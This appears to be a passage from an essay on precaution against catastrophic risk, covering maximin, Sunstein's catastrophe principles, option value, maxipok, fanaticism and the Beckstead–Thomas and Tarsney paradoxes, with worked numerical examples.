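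CERN's 2008 safety review of its Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, also had to cover microscopic black holes. Standard theory predicts that they would evaporate at once. If they didn't, the ones that cosmic rays should already have made on Earth would mostly have flown straight through the planet, while a collider might make some slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones and have survived for a very long time. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* says that physicists never published odds of a disaster, but that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety question, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

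### What if the safety argument is wrong?

No argument deserves that much confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over 1 in a million. Replacing 1 in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ makes almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw.

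The chance of a flaw may even be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. The flaw could be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

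Several independent arguments can reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in a billion. On the same figures, meeting a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ would take four independent arguments, which would be hard to find because physicists' arguments often rely on the same theories.

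The hardest number to choose is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Suppose someone claims that a new kettle will end the world, and a physicist writes a careful refutation. With the figures above, the kettle would have a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. That is absurd, because even if the physicist has made a mistake, our experience with kettles gives us every reason to think this one is harmless. The formula is a good reason to distrust 10⁻⁴⁰, but it doesn't supply this kind of evidence, so we can't use it to judge whether the collider is closer to the kettle or to a real threat.

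### How much depends on the tail?

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that cost-benefit analysis can break down if the tail of possible climate damage is fat enough. He called this result the dismal theorem. It assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Under that assumption, a fat enough tail makes the expected value of saving one extra dollar for the future infinite.

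Suppose each further degree of warming halves what people can consume, and each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If each degree is also a tenth as likely as the last, its contribution to the expected value of an extra dollar is four tenths of the one before, so the total is finite. With a fat tail, each degree is eventually only slightly less likely than the last, so the contributions grow and the total is infinite.

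Weitzman thought the tail was fat because our knowledge is limited. We estimate the spread of possible outcomes from little data, and our uncertainty about the true spread fattens the tail of our forecast, even if the true distribution has thin tails. This is a problem for the four quadrants, because it could apply to almost any technology with a short record. If it does, the test for fat tails picks out new technologies rather than especially dangerous ones.

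We can also infer little about extreme warming from data about moderate warming. Suppose the middle estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 degrees, with a 16 per cent chance of more than 4.5 degrees. The chance of more than 10 degrees is about 1 in 650,000 if the possible warming follows a bell curve, but about 1 in 670 if its logarithm does. If, above 4.5 degrees, the chance of exceeding a given level of warming falls by a factor of eight each time that level doubles, the chance of more than 10 degrees is about 1 in 70.

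The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and zero consumption counts as infinitely bad. A society that held this view of zero consumption would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of total loss, which no society does. He also argued that governments can learn and change course, so a climate catastrophe would require a long failure of policy as well as bad luck with the climate.

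Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, which disappears if we put any limit on how bad the outcome can be. But Weitzman had already answered that the result then depends heavily on the limit. In the example with a halving for every degree and the fattest of the three tails, counting damage up to 15 degrees instead of 10 makes the total more than a hundred times larger.

Read thinks we can avoid this dispute, because when the possible gain is small and the possible loss has no clear limit, we don't need detailed models to know that we should act. That is a good argument for cutting emissions, but it doesn't settle how fast to cut them, since cheap energy is not a small gain. Research can help with that question by lowering the probability we give to extreme warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its earlier range by combining evidence from physics, temperature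 records and ancient climates, and judged it very likely that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 2 and 5 degrees of warming.

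## When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

Regulators often have to decide before research has narrowed the odds of a disaster. Taleb and colleagues would have them treat ruin as infinitely bad, but the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) defends precaution against catastrophe without that assumption. It argues that maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, is reasonable in certain circumstances, even if it would be a bad general rule.

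In Gardiner's example, you must choose between two options with no idea how likely the bad outcomes are. Under the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under the second, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. The maximin rule selects the second option, and almost everyone would choose it too.

Planning for the worst case can be sensible even if being shot isn't infinitely bad. Suppose it is 10,000 times as bad as an extra $50 is good, and the bad outcome is equally likely under both options. The first option then has the higher expected value only if that likelihood is below about 1 in 10,000. Someone with no evidence about the likelihood has no reason to believe it is that low.

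### Rawls's three conditions

Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles of a just society. Rawls thought of maximin as a rule of thumb for unusual situations with three features:

1. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares very little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
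3. The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the maximin rule most appropriate when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Gardiner's principle is that we should take precautions against the worst case when these conditions hold.

Gardiner's principle applies much less often than plain maximin. In the first version of the pesticide example, maximin favoured the old product. Even if nobody has any flood records, the second and third conditions of Gardiner's principle fail there, because the farmers would give up much better harvests by keeping the old pesticide and the new one's worst outcome is bearable. If a flood would kill the river, the third condition holds, but the farmers still care about their harvests. The principle would clearly favour the old pesticide only if the two also gave nearly the same harvests.

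Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes inventions such as the creature that a new radio frequency might wake. Calling a threat realistic means judging how likely it is, which seems to conflict with the first condition, but a rough judgement can be reliable when a precise one isn't. A doctor may know that a new drug could plausibly damage the liver, because similar drugs do, without knowing whether it will harm one patient in 50 or one in 5,000. A great deal still depends on where we set the threshold for a realistic threat, because a threat just above it can determine the whole decision, while one just below it counts for nothing.

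Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable forecasts of the damage, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. The case that genetically modified crops meet the conditions is weaker, because Golden Rice might have saved the sight and lives of many children, a gain that would matter greatly to their families.

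*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that Gardiner's principle doesn't match our intuitions even about the standard environmental cases, and that several different practices, modelled on navigation, do better. This objection counts against calling the principle the core of precaution, but it doesn't show that the principle gives bad advice when its conditions hold.

### Sunstein's principles for catastrophe

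Sunstein argues that the unrestricted strong version leads to paralysis, but he has defended special rules for catastrophes for about twenty years. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators might do best to follow maximin when they face catastrophic risks and can't assign probabilities to them. He also wanted a principle for irreversible harms, and margins of safety for some lesser risks.

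A year later, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gave three reasons for treating catastrophes differently. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is. Politicians may delay without good reason because the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits come much later. Regulators may also face uncertainty instead of risk.

The first two reasons are consistent with cost-benefit analysis, since they only explain why people might do it badly. Only the third could justify maximin. Sunstein (2021) argued in *Averting Catastrophe* that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic.

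### Is maximin trivial, or much too cautious?

Sunstein has also examined four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. One is that Gardiner's version is trivial, because nobody needs a principle to see that we should spend a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. In real disputes, precaution is expensive. Sunstein thinks it implausible that governments could care very little about the cost of doing everything possible about climate change, because much higher energy prices would increase poverty and unemployment.

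This objection has force, but "little" can be relative. Gardiner claimed that the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable, especially when compared with the possible damage. A moderate programme of emission cuts might meet that description even if the fastest possible one doesn't. But if the condition is relaxed in this way, someone has to compare the costs with the damage, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

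Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option almost guarantees great wealth, with a 1 in a million chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second, which is absurd. Sunstein replies that the example gives probabilities, whereas maximin is defended for cases without them. He accepts that the objection applies if regulators know, say, that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, because they would be foolish to spend whatever it takes to remove so small a risk.

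Some economists deny that there are cases without probabilities. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises, but this doesn't mean that the dogs never face uncertainty. Similarly, the social theorist Jon Elster argued that a political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

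Friedman's defenders could reply that a regulator has to act anyway, and that her choice will make sense only at some odds. That seems right, but she still needs a way to choose the odds. One old suggestion is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the chance of disaster does depend on how we divide the possibilities. It is a half if they are "disaster" and "no disaster", but two thirds if we split disasters into mild and severe ones.

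The objection Sunstein finds most forceful is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, which may be enough to make a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and its probability is between 1 and 5 per cent. The expected loss is then between $1 billion and $5 billion. Judged by expected value, a precaution that removes the risk is worth buying if it costs less than $1 billion, but not if it costs more than $5 billion. The exact probability matters only if the cost falls between those figures. Still, Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty sometimes occurs, perhaps early in a pandemic or when a technology is new.

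### What does playing safe give up?

When there really are no probabilities, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by avoiding it. In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the other has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first. But if the difference between 10 and 15 matters a lot and the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, Sunstein sees no need to choose the first option.

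We can test this reply by calculating how likely the worst outcome must be for the cautious option to be better. If the worst outcome is equally likely under both options, the cautious one has the higher expected value only when that likelihood is above 5 in 6, so it makes sense only for someone nearly convinced that things will go badly. Sunstein adds that the gap between −5 and −6 might be a matter of life and death. In that case, the scale doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are, and something like −600 would be more accurate than −6. The cautious option would then be better whenever the worst outcome has more than a 1 in 120 chance.

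In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it. A ban would maximise expected value only if the bad outcome were more than 99.5 per cent likely. Sunstein suggests that in cases like this we might do the opposite of maximin and choose the option with the best possible outcome.

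Comparing gains and losses in this way is a crude cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It needs more information than maximin does, because the regulator has to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. Sunstein thinks regulators usually have this information, though he admits some comparisons may be hard, such as weighing the deaths from a pandemic against the expense of controlling it.

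He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser hazards, some of them 90 per cent likely. As an invented example, suppose the society has $100 billion to spend, and there are 20 possible catastrophes that cost $50 billion each to remove and 20 lesser hazards that cost $5 billion each. If the society starts with the catastrophes, it can remove two of them and none of the lesser hazards. The same money could have removed all the lesser hazards.

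Maximin does even worse here than Sunstein suggests. If the catastrophes are equally bad and at most one will happen, removing two leaves the worst possible outcome unchanged, so the rule gives no reason to remove them. If one catastrophe is slightly worse than the others, the rule favours removing that one even if it takes the whole budget.

Gardiner's second condition prevents this, because everyone would care about losing half the budget. But if there were 200 possible catastrophes and each cost $1 billion to remove, the society might care little about spending $1 billion on any one of them and still be unable to afford to remove them all. So the regulator has to apply the condition to the whole programme rather than to each decision separately, as with the three pesticides.

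Sunstein's alternative is to secure a minimum and then aim for the largest benefit. He compares this with experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which most people who were asked how to distribute goods wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a floor. Sunstein recognises that these preferences about distribution are only indirect evidence about catastrophes, but his proposal avoids much of the extravagance of maximin.

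### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A regulator who has probabilities can still be more cautious than maximizing expected value would require. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that gives worse outcomes extra weight but still counts the better ones.

One way to calculate an option's expected value is to start with its worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Under Buchak's rule, a cautious person multiplies each improvement by a number smaller than its chance, such as the chance squared.

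Suppose the new pesticide is worth 15 in an ordinary year and −1,000 in a flood, and the chance of a flood is 1 in 200. Its expected value is about 9.9, against 7.0 for the old one, so a regulator who follows expected value approves it. A cautious regulator starts at −1,000 and adds the improvement an ordinary year would bring, 1,015, multiplied by the square of its probability (0.995² ≈ 0.990). The total is about 4.9, less than the old pesticide's 7.0, so she keeps the old one. If an ordinary year were worth 20 instead of 15, the total would be about 9.8 and she would approve the new one.

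Squaring roughly doubles the weight of an unlikely disaster, and other versions of the rule could increase it much more. Maximin is the extreme version, which gives no weight to an improvement on the worst outcome unless that improvement is certain. In every less extreme version, a large enough benefit can justify some risk of a finite loss.

Buchak thinks reasonable people differ in how cautious they are. When we choose for others and don't know their attitudes to risk, she argues, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. We don't know the attitudes of the future people who will live with the effects of our climate policy, so we should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that aversion to risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle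 than aversion to missing probabilities. If she is right, the case for the principle depends less on pure uncertainty, which is rare.

Buchak's argument depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be. She says it would be unreasonable to turn down a career in music that you strongly prefer if you had a 98 per cent chance of succeeding, or to pursue it if you had a 0.1 per cent chance. That leaves a very wide range of reasonable caution, and climate policy would depend on the most cautious end of it.

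### The value of waiting

Sunstein's other principle is about irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in environmental economics in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher's example was a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers.

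OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the argument with a forest and two periods. In this version, with invented figures, a government can clear a forest for farming now or later. There is an even chance that the forest contains a valuable medicinal plant, and biologists will know whether it does by the next period.

| | This period | Next period, with the plant | Next period, without it | Expected total |
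|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Keep it for good | 20 | 150 | 10 | 100 |
| Wait, then decide | 20 | 150 | 60 | 125 |

A simple cost-benefit analysis compares the first two rows and favours clearing the forest. But the government does better by waiting, because it can then keep the forest if the plant is there and clear it if not. If it cleared the forest now, it could not act on what the biologists find.

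In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes two ways economists measure this advantage. If the forest is still standing after the first period, the new information raises its value from 100 to 125. He calls this gain of 25 the quasi-option value. The second measure also counts the income the government gives up by not farming at once, so being able to wait improves its best result by only 5, from 120 to 125.

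The argument doesn't assume infinite losses or risk aversion, since the government is still maximising expected value. But it does assume that the government will learn something by waiting. If the biologists would still know nothing by the next period, waiting would be worth only 100 and the government should clear the forest now. Where the feared harm is ruin, the government must be able to learn about the risk without the disaster happening first.

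"Irreversible" also needs a narrower meaning than usual, because every choice uses up time that nobody can get back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, separates the economists' concern with flexibility from the idea that some losses are unique. Someone who mourns an extinct species doesn't see it as interchangeable with money. Sunstein stresses that this doesn't make the species infinitely valuable. Its uniqueness affects how we should think about the loss but doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it.

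### When precaution is the irreversible choice

The American judge Richard Posner used option value to argue for early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He reasoned that modest cuts now would give us the option of stopping or slowing global warming more cheaply later. Sunstein agrees that the point is important but notes that the spending is irreversible too. A country that replaces its coal plants can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small, and if it builds nuclear reactors instead, it may risk other irreversible harm.

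Suppose that replacing the plants costs 60, that there is an even chance the danger is real, and that scientists will know by the next period whether it is. If the country acts now, it pays 60 for certain. If it waits, it pays only if the danger is real, so the average cost is 30 plus half of any extra damage caused by the delay. Waiting is therefore better only if the extra damage is less than 60. If delay could make a ruinous process impossible to stop, the extra damage would be enormous, and the same calculation would strongly favour acting now.

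Option value can also count against environmental protection in practice. The OECD describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Committing to the clean-up now meant giving up a year to learn more about its value. People implicitly wanted compensation for this equal to more than 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay for cleaner water. In a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, option value did support more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD found few other estimates, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

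Sunstein concluded that the irreversible damage from climate change justified accepting the irreversible costs of larger emission cuts. He compared the likely losses on both sides rather than giving environmental losses automatic priority.

### Where Sunstein and Taleb still disagree

Sunstein and Taleb disagree less about catastrophe than their dispute over the general precautionary principle suggests. Sunstein cites Taleb and colleagues on how interactions between a system's parts can make predictions unreliable. When waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks it reasonable to take strong measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, whether from a pandemic, climate change or artificial intelligence. He accepts that this may sometimes lead to too much precaution.

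Sunstein's principle is broader in one respect, because it covers disasters from which a society can recover, such as terrorist attacks, whereas Taleb and colleagues apply theirs only to ruin. But Sunstein wants regulators to use probabilities whenever they have them, and to consider a precaution's costs and the benefits it would prevent. He opposes eliminating every worst-case scenario involving genetically modified food, for example, because that might deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. Taleb and colleagues hold that no such benefit can justify a risk of ruin.

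The disagreement matters most for a technology that might cause human extinction but might also save millions of lives, when nobody can give probabilities for either outcome. The ruin-restricted principle would block the technology until its developers had all but proved it safe. Sunstein thinks that neither a simple rule nor decision theory can settle such a case, and that regulators have to use their own judgement.

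## Does avoiding ruin become fanatical, and what if every option risks ruin?

In the case that Sunstein leaves to judgement, the technology might end humanity, while refusing it leads to deaths but not extinction. If refusing it might also end humanity, then every option risks ruin, and a rule that simply forbids such risks forbids every option.

### Pascal and the catastrophe principle

Neil Manson raised this problem for what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they doubt that God exists, because unbelievers might suffer for ever. Critics answer that there might be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. If mere possibility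 is enough, the danger of eternal punishment is also a reason not to believe.

Precautions might also lead to catastrophe. Suppose that burning fossil fuels might make the planet uninhabitable. Giving them up quickly might wreck the world economy, the collapse might lead to a nuclear war, and the nuclear winter that followed might kill everyone. This second chain of events is long and far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle requires only that it be possible.

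Counting ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help, because every option then has an infinite expected cost, as we have seen, and Sunstein's paralysis returns.

Taleb and colleagues partly anticipate this difficulty, which is one reason they prefer to remove threats and put up barriers rather than add countermeasures. Where barriers are impossible, they allow other measures if scientists have adequately evaluated the possible global harm. This concession matters because evaluating a measure meant to prevent ruin requires comparing its risk with the risk of going without it.

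They are harsher about the argument that genetically modified crops could prevent famine, which they liken to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison works because a poor man who refuses to play stays alive. If refusing could also kill him, he would want to compare the two risks.

### Adding up the risks on both sides

If every option risks ruin, the natural way to repair the principle is to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin from any cause, including the precaution itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply to Sunstein, that a precaution against one harm should not raise the overall level of threat.

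The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a similar rule, "maxipok", which tells us to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He counts both extinction and other permanent, drastic losses of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes. He offers maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle.

To see how the repair works, suppose that humanity faces a standing 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. A new technology would end this risk for good, but switching it on has a one-off 2 per cent chance of causing extinction. With these invented figures, the total chance of extinction develops as follows:

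| Years from now | Never use the technology | Use it now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2% |

Waiting about 20 years carries the same risk of extinction as using the technology. The ruin-restricted principle would forbid the technology, because a 2 per cent risk is far too high for a principle that requires near-certainty of safety. Humanity would then probably be extinct after 1,000 years. A rule that minimises the total chance of ruin would recommend using the technology, but only over a time horizon longer than about 20 years. The rule therefore has to specify a horizon, and over a shorter one it would recommend waiting.

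She could also wait while engineers make the technology safer. Each year of delay lowers her chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the engineers reduce the one-off risk by more than that each year. If they can halve that risk every five years, the best time to switch the technology on is after about seven years, when the total risk, including the seven years of standing risk, is about 1.45 per cent. Waiting longer would raise the total risk, so the rule can support a long delay but not an indefinite one.

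Such figures are rarely available in real cases, but people can sometimes compare risks without them. Stefánsson gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A planner might have good evidence that it would make a catastrophe from global warming less likely, but also suspect that such a radical measure could cause an unforeseen disaster. Stefánsson thinks she could still judge that it lowers the first risk by more than it raises the second, even if she can't say by how much.

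But if she can't make even that comparison, she can't choose by minimising the total chance of ruin. Manson's objection therefore still applies to threats for which there is no evidence either way.

### The price of a tiny reduction

The repaired rule, the two-score rule from the discussion of Peterson's theorem, is consistent. It gives avoiding ruin lexical priority because it ranks options first by their chance of catastrophe and uses everything else only to break ties.

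Suppose that the total risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and that a safety measure would cut it to 0.999999 per cent, a reduction of 1 in 100 million. Adopting the measure would mean giving up a medicine that would save a million lives. Under the rule, we would have to adopt it anyway, even if the medicine would save a billion lives, provided that losing those people didn't itself make extinction more likely.

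The proviso makes the rule less extreme than it sounds. A rich and healthy society is probably better at deflecting asteroids and stopping pandemics than a poor and sick one, so the rule allows spending on hospitals and schools. But under the rule, these count only for their contribution to survival. Their other benefits could matter only when two options carried the same chance of extinction, which would hardly ever happen, because almost any use of money changes that chance a little.

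Maximising expected value can lead to nearly the same place without any lexical priority, if the future is big enough. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a calculation in which Bostrom supposes that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. He still finds that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His figures in fact imply ten billion times more than that.)

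Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, some gain is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states the version for losses, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Tarsney notes that philosophers commonly word the definition so that it also covers people who regard one outcome as infinitely worse than all the others and would accept any finite loss to make it less likely. Anyone who gives avoiding ruin lexical priority is fanatical in this broader sense.

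### Double or nothing

Ignoring ruin and counting only expected value can be just as extreme. Suppose a gambler can stake everything she has on a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling her money and a 49 per cent chance of losing it all. If she values every dollar equally, the bet is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times what she already has, so she takes it. If she wins and can make the same bet again, she accepts for the same reason.

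| Bets in a row | Fortune if she wins them all | Chance that she has anything left | Expected fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the original | 51% | 1.02 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | about 1 in 840 | 1.22 times |
| 20 | about a million times | about 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 times |

Her expected fortune keeps growing while her chance of having any money left falls towards zero. Under her rule she should accept every offer, so if the offers continue, she is almost certain to end up with nothing. In Peters's coin game, by contrast, the player kept 60 per cent of her money after each loss.

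Now suppose the stake is everyone's future instead of her money, with a 49 per cent chance of extinction and a 51 per cent chance of gaining a second civilisation as good as our own. Someone who maximises the expected total value of all lives would take this bet, and would take it again after winning.

A person who gives priority to avoiding ruin refuses the first bet, which seems obviously right. But the same rule made her give up the medicine to reduce the risk of ruin by 1 in 100 million. Most people would want to refuse the bet and keep the medicine, which means giving great weight to avoiding ruin without always putting it first. It is hard to find a general theory that does this.

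### The devil at the deathbed

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why that is hard. In their story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

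Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the odds. If every swap is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket must be better than the first. A theory that implies this is *reckless*. A theory is *timid* if at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, timid, or non-transitive.

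The devil's swaps are harder to escape than the double-or-nothing bets. Someone can refuse a 49 per cent chance of ruin without being timid, but to refuse the devil they must at some point turn down ten times the prize to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk.

People who give priority to avoiding ruin are timid whenever ruin is at stake, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that this timidity has strange consequences. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a win starts a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to alter the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it misfires and saves only 999. The altered machine is clearly better. With a second alteration, it usually saves 100,000, but saves 998 if it misfires. After 1,000 such alterations, the machine saves an astronomical number of people, or nobody if it misfires.

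If every alteration was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original. But together, the alterations lowered the chance of saving anyone from 10 to 9.9 per cent while vastly increasing the number of lives that could be saved, and a timid theory has to reject some trade of this kind.

Timidity can also make a decision depend on events that have nothing to do with it. Suppose a theory is timid because it caps the total value of everything that ever happens. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the total may already be near the cap, and helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then have almost no value under the theory.

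### In favour of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that we should accept recklessness. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a hypothetical choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly use the money to save a child from malaria. The other studies how to run human minds on an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Your donation to it has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Wilkinson's intuition favours saving the child, but he argues that funding the research is better.

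He gives several reasons to distrust the intuition. Studies have found that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If we tend to treat small probabilities as zero, our discomfort with the research charity may be the same mistake.

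This evidence helps defenders of precaution because it suggests that people take small risks of disaster too lightly. It gives less support to fanaticism, because the jurors changed their verdicts too little when the probability changed, whereas someone who prefers to save the child may fully understand how small 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is.

Wilkinson also argues that whether one gamble is better than another shouldn't depend on scale. If saving one person for certain is better than a 90 per cent chance of saving two, then saving a million for certain should be better than a 90 per cent chance of saving two million. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. They must also let events in ancient Egypt affect which gamble is better today.

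One common objection is that each of us lives only once, so a policy of taking very long shots is unlikely to succeed for any one of us. He replies that how well the world goes depends on countless choices by different people, and over enough of them, luck averages out. That may be true of donations to charity, but it doesn't work for risks of human extinction, because a single extinction would leave nobody to make further choices or benefit from them.

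Defenders of precaution should be careful about relying on Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism. Fanaticism gives them a reason to take a tiny chance of extinction seriously, but it can also favour almost certain extinction. Tarsney describes a choice between two options. The first guarantees all sentient life a good future lasting hundreds of millions of years. The second offers a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future, with instant annihilation otherwise. If there is no limit to how good the better future could be, a fanatic has to choose the second option.

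Taleb and colleagues would refuse it, because they treat extinction as infinitely bad and all gains as finite. If gains can be infinite too, as in Wilkinson's example, that defence fails.

In an online discussion of his paper, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, Wilkinson says he would accept Pascal's wager where the stakes are moral rather than personal. He is more hopeful about avoiding "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and backs the demand with a fantastic promise or threat. Since the mugger is trying to exploit you, a better rule for dealing with strategic opponents might imply that you should keep the wallet, but he admits he has no concrete proposal.

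### Small changes to a large risk

Tarsney points out that real choices rarely look like the one between the two charities. Humanity might survive or die out whether or not we act, and at most we can change the risk slightly. So someone who wants to avoid fanaticism can't just say that we may ignore very unlikely outcomes. She has to say that a large enough sure benefit is better than a small enough reduction in the risk of extinction, whether that risk starts at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

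He proves that anyone who always reasons like this will have circular preferences. The proof assumes only that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one and that any outcome could be a little better or a little worse. A draw from four equally likely cards illustrates the proof. Each number shows what you get if its card comes up.

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
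| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one trade | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After four trades | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds 1 to all four cards and then takes 5 away from one, a different card each time. Someone who thinks a sure gain of 1 makes up for a 1 in 4 chance of a loss, however large, will accept all four trades and end up with 4 for certain instead of 5.

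Nobody would dismiss a 1 in 4 chance like this, but with a million cards, bigger losses and a million trades, the same sequence works on someone who dismisses chances of 1 in a million. Tarsney admits that such long circles would be hard to exploit in practice, but he still considers them a serious drawback.

He suggests a middle position, in which you have no fixed preference between a sure benefit and a tiny change in risk. You may choose either, but you have to remember your earlier choices and stay consistent with them. In the example, you could make the first three trades but would then have to refuse the fourth, because it would leave you worse off than at the start whichever card came up.

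That prevents a certain loss, but not a likely one. After three trades, you have a 75 per cent chance of ending up with 3 instead of 5. Tarsney accepts that continuing to trade for as long as consistency allows might be unreasonable, though he doesn't think it is clearly irrational. The position has a further drawback for a regulator, because it permits her either to refuse or to insist on almost any precaution with a small effect.

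### Ignoring very small risks

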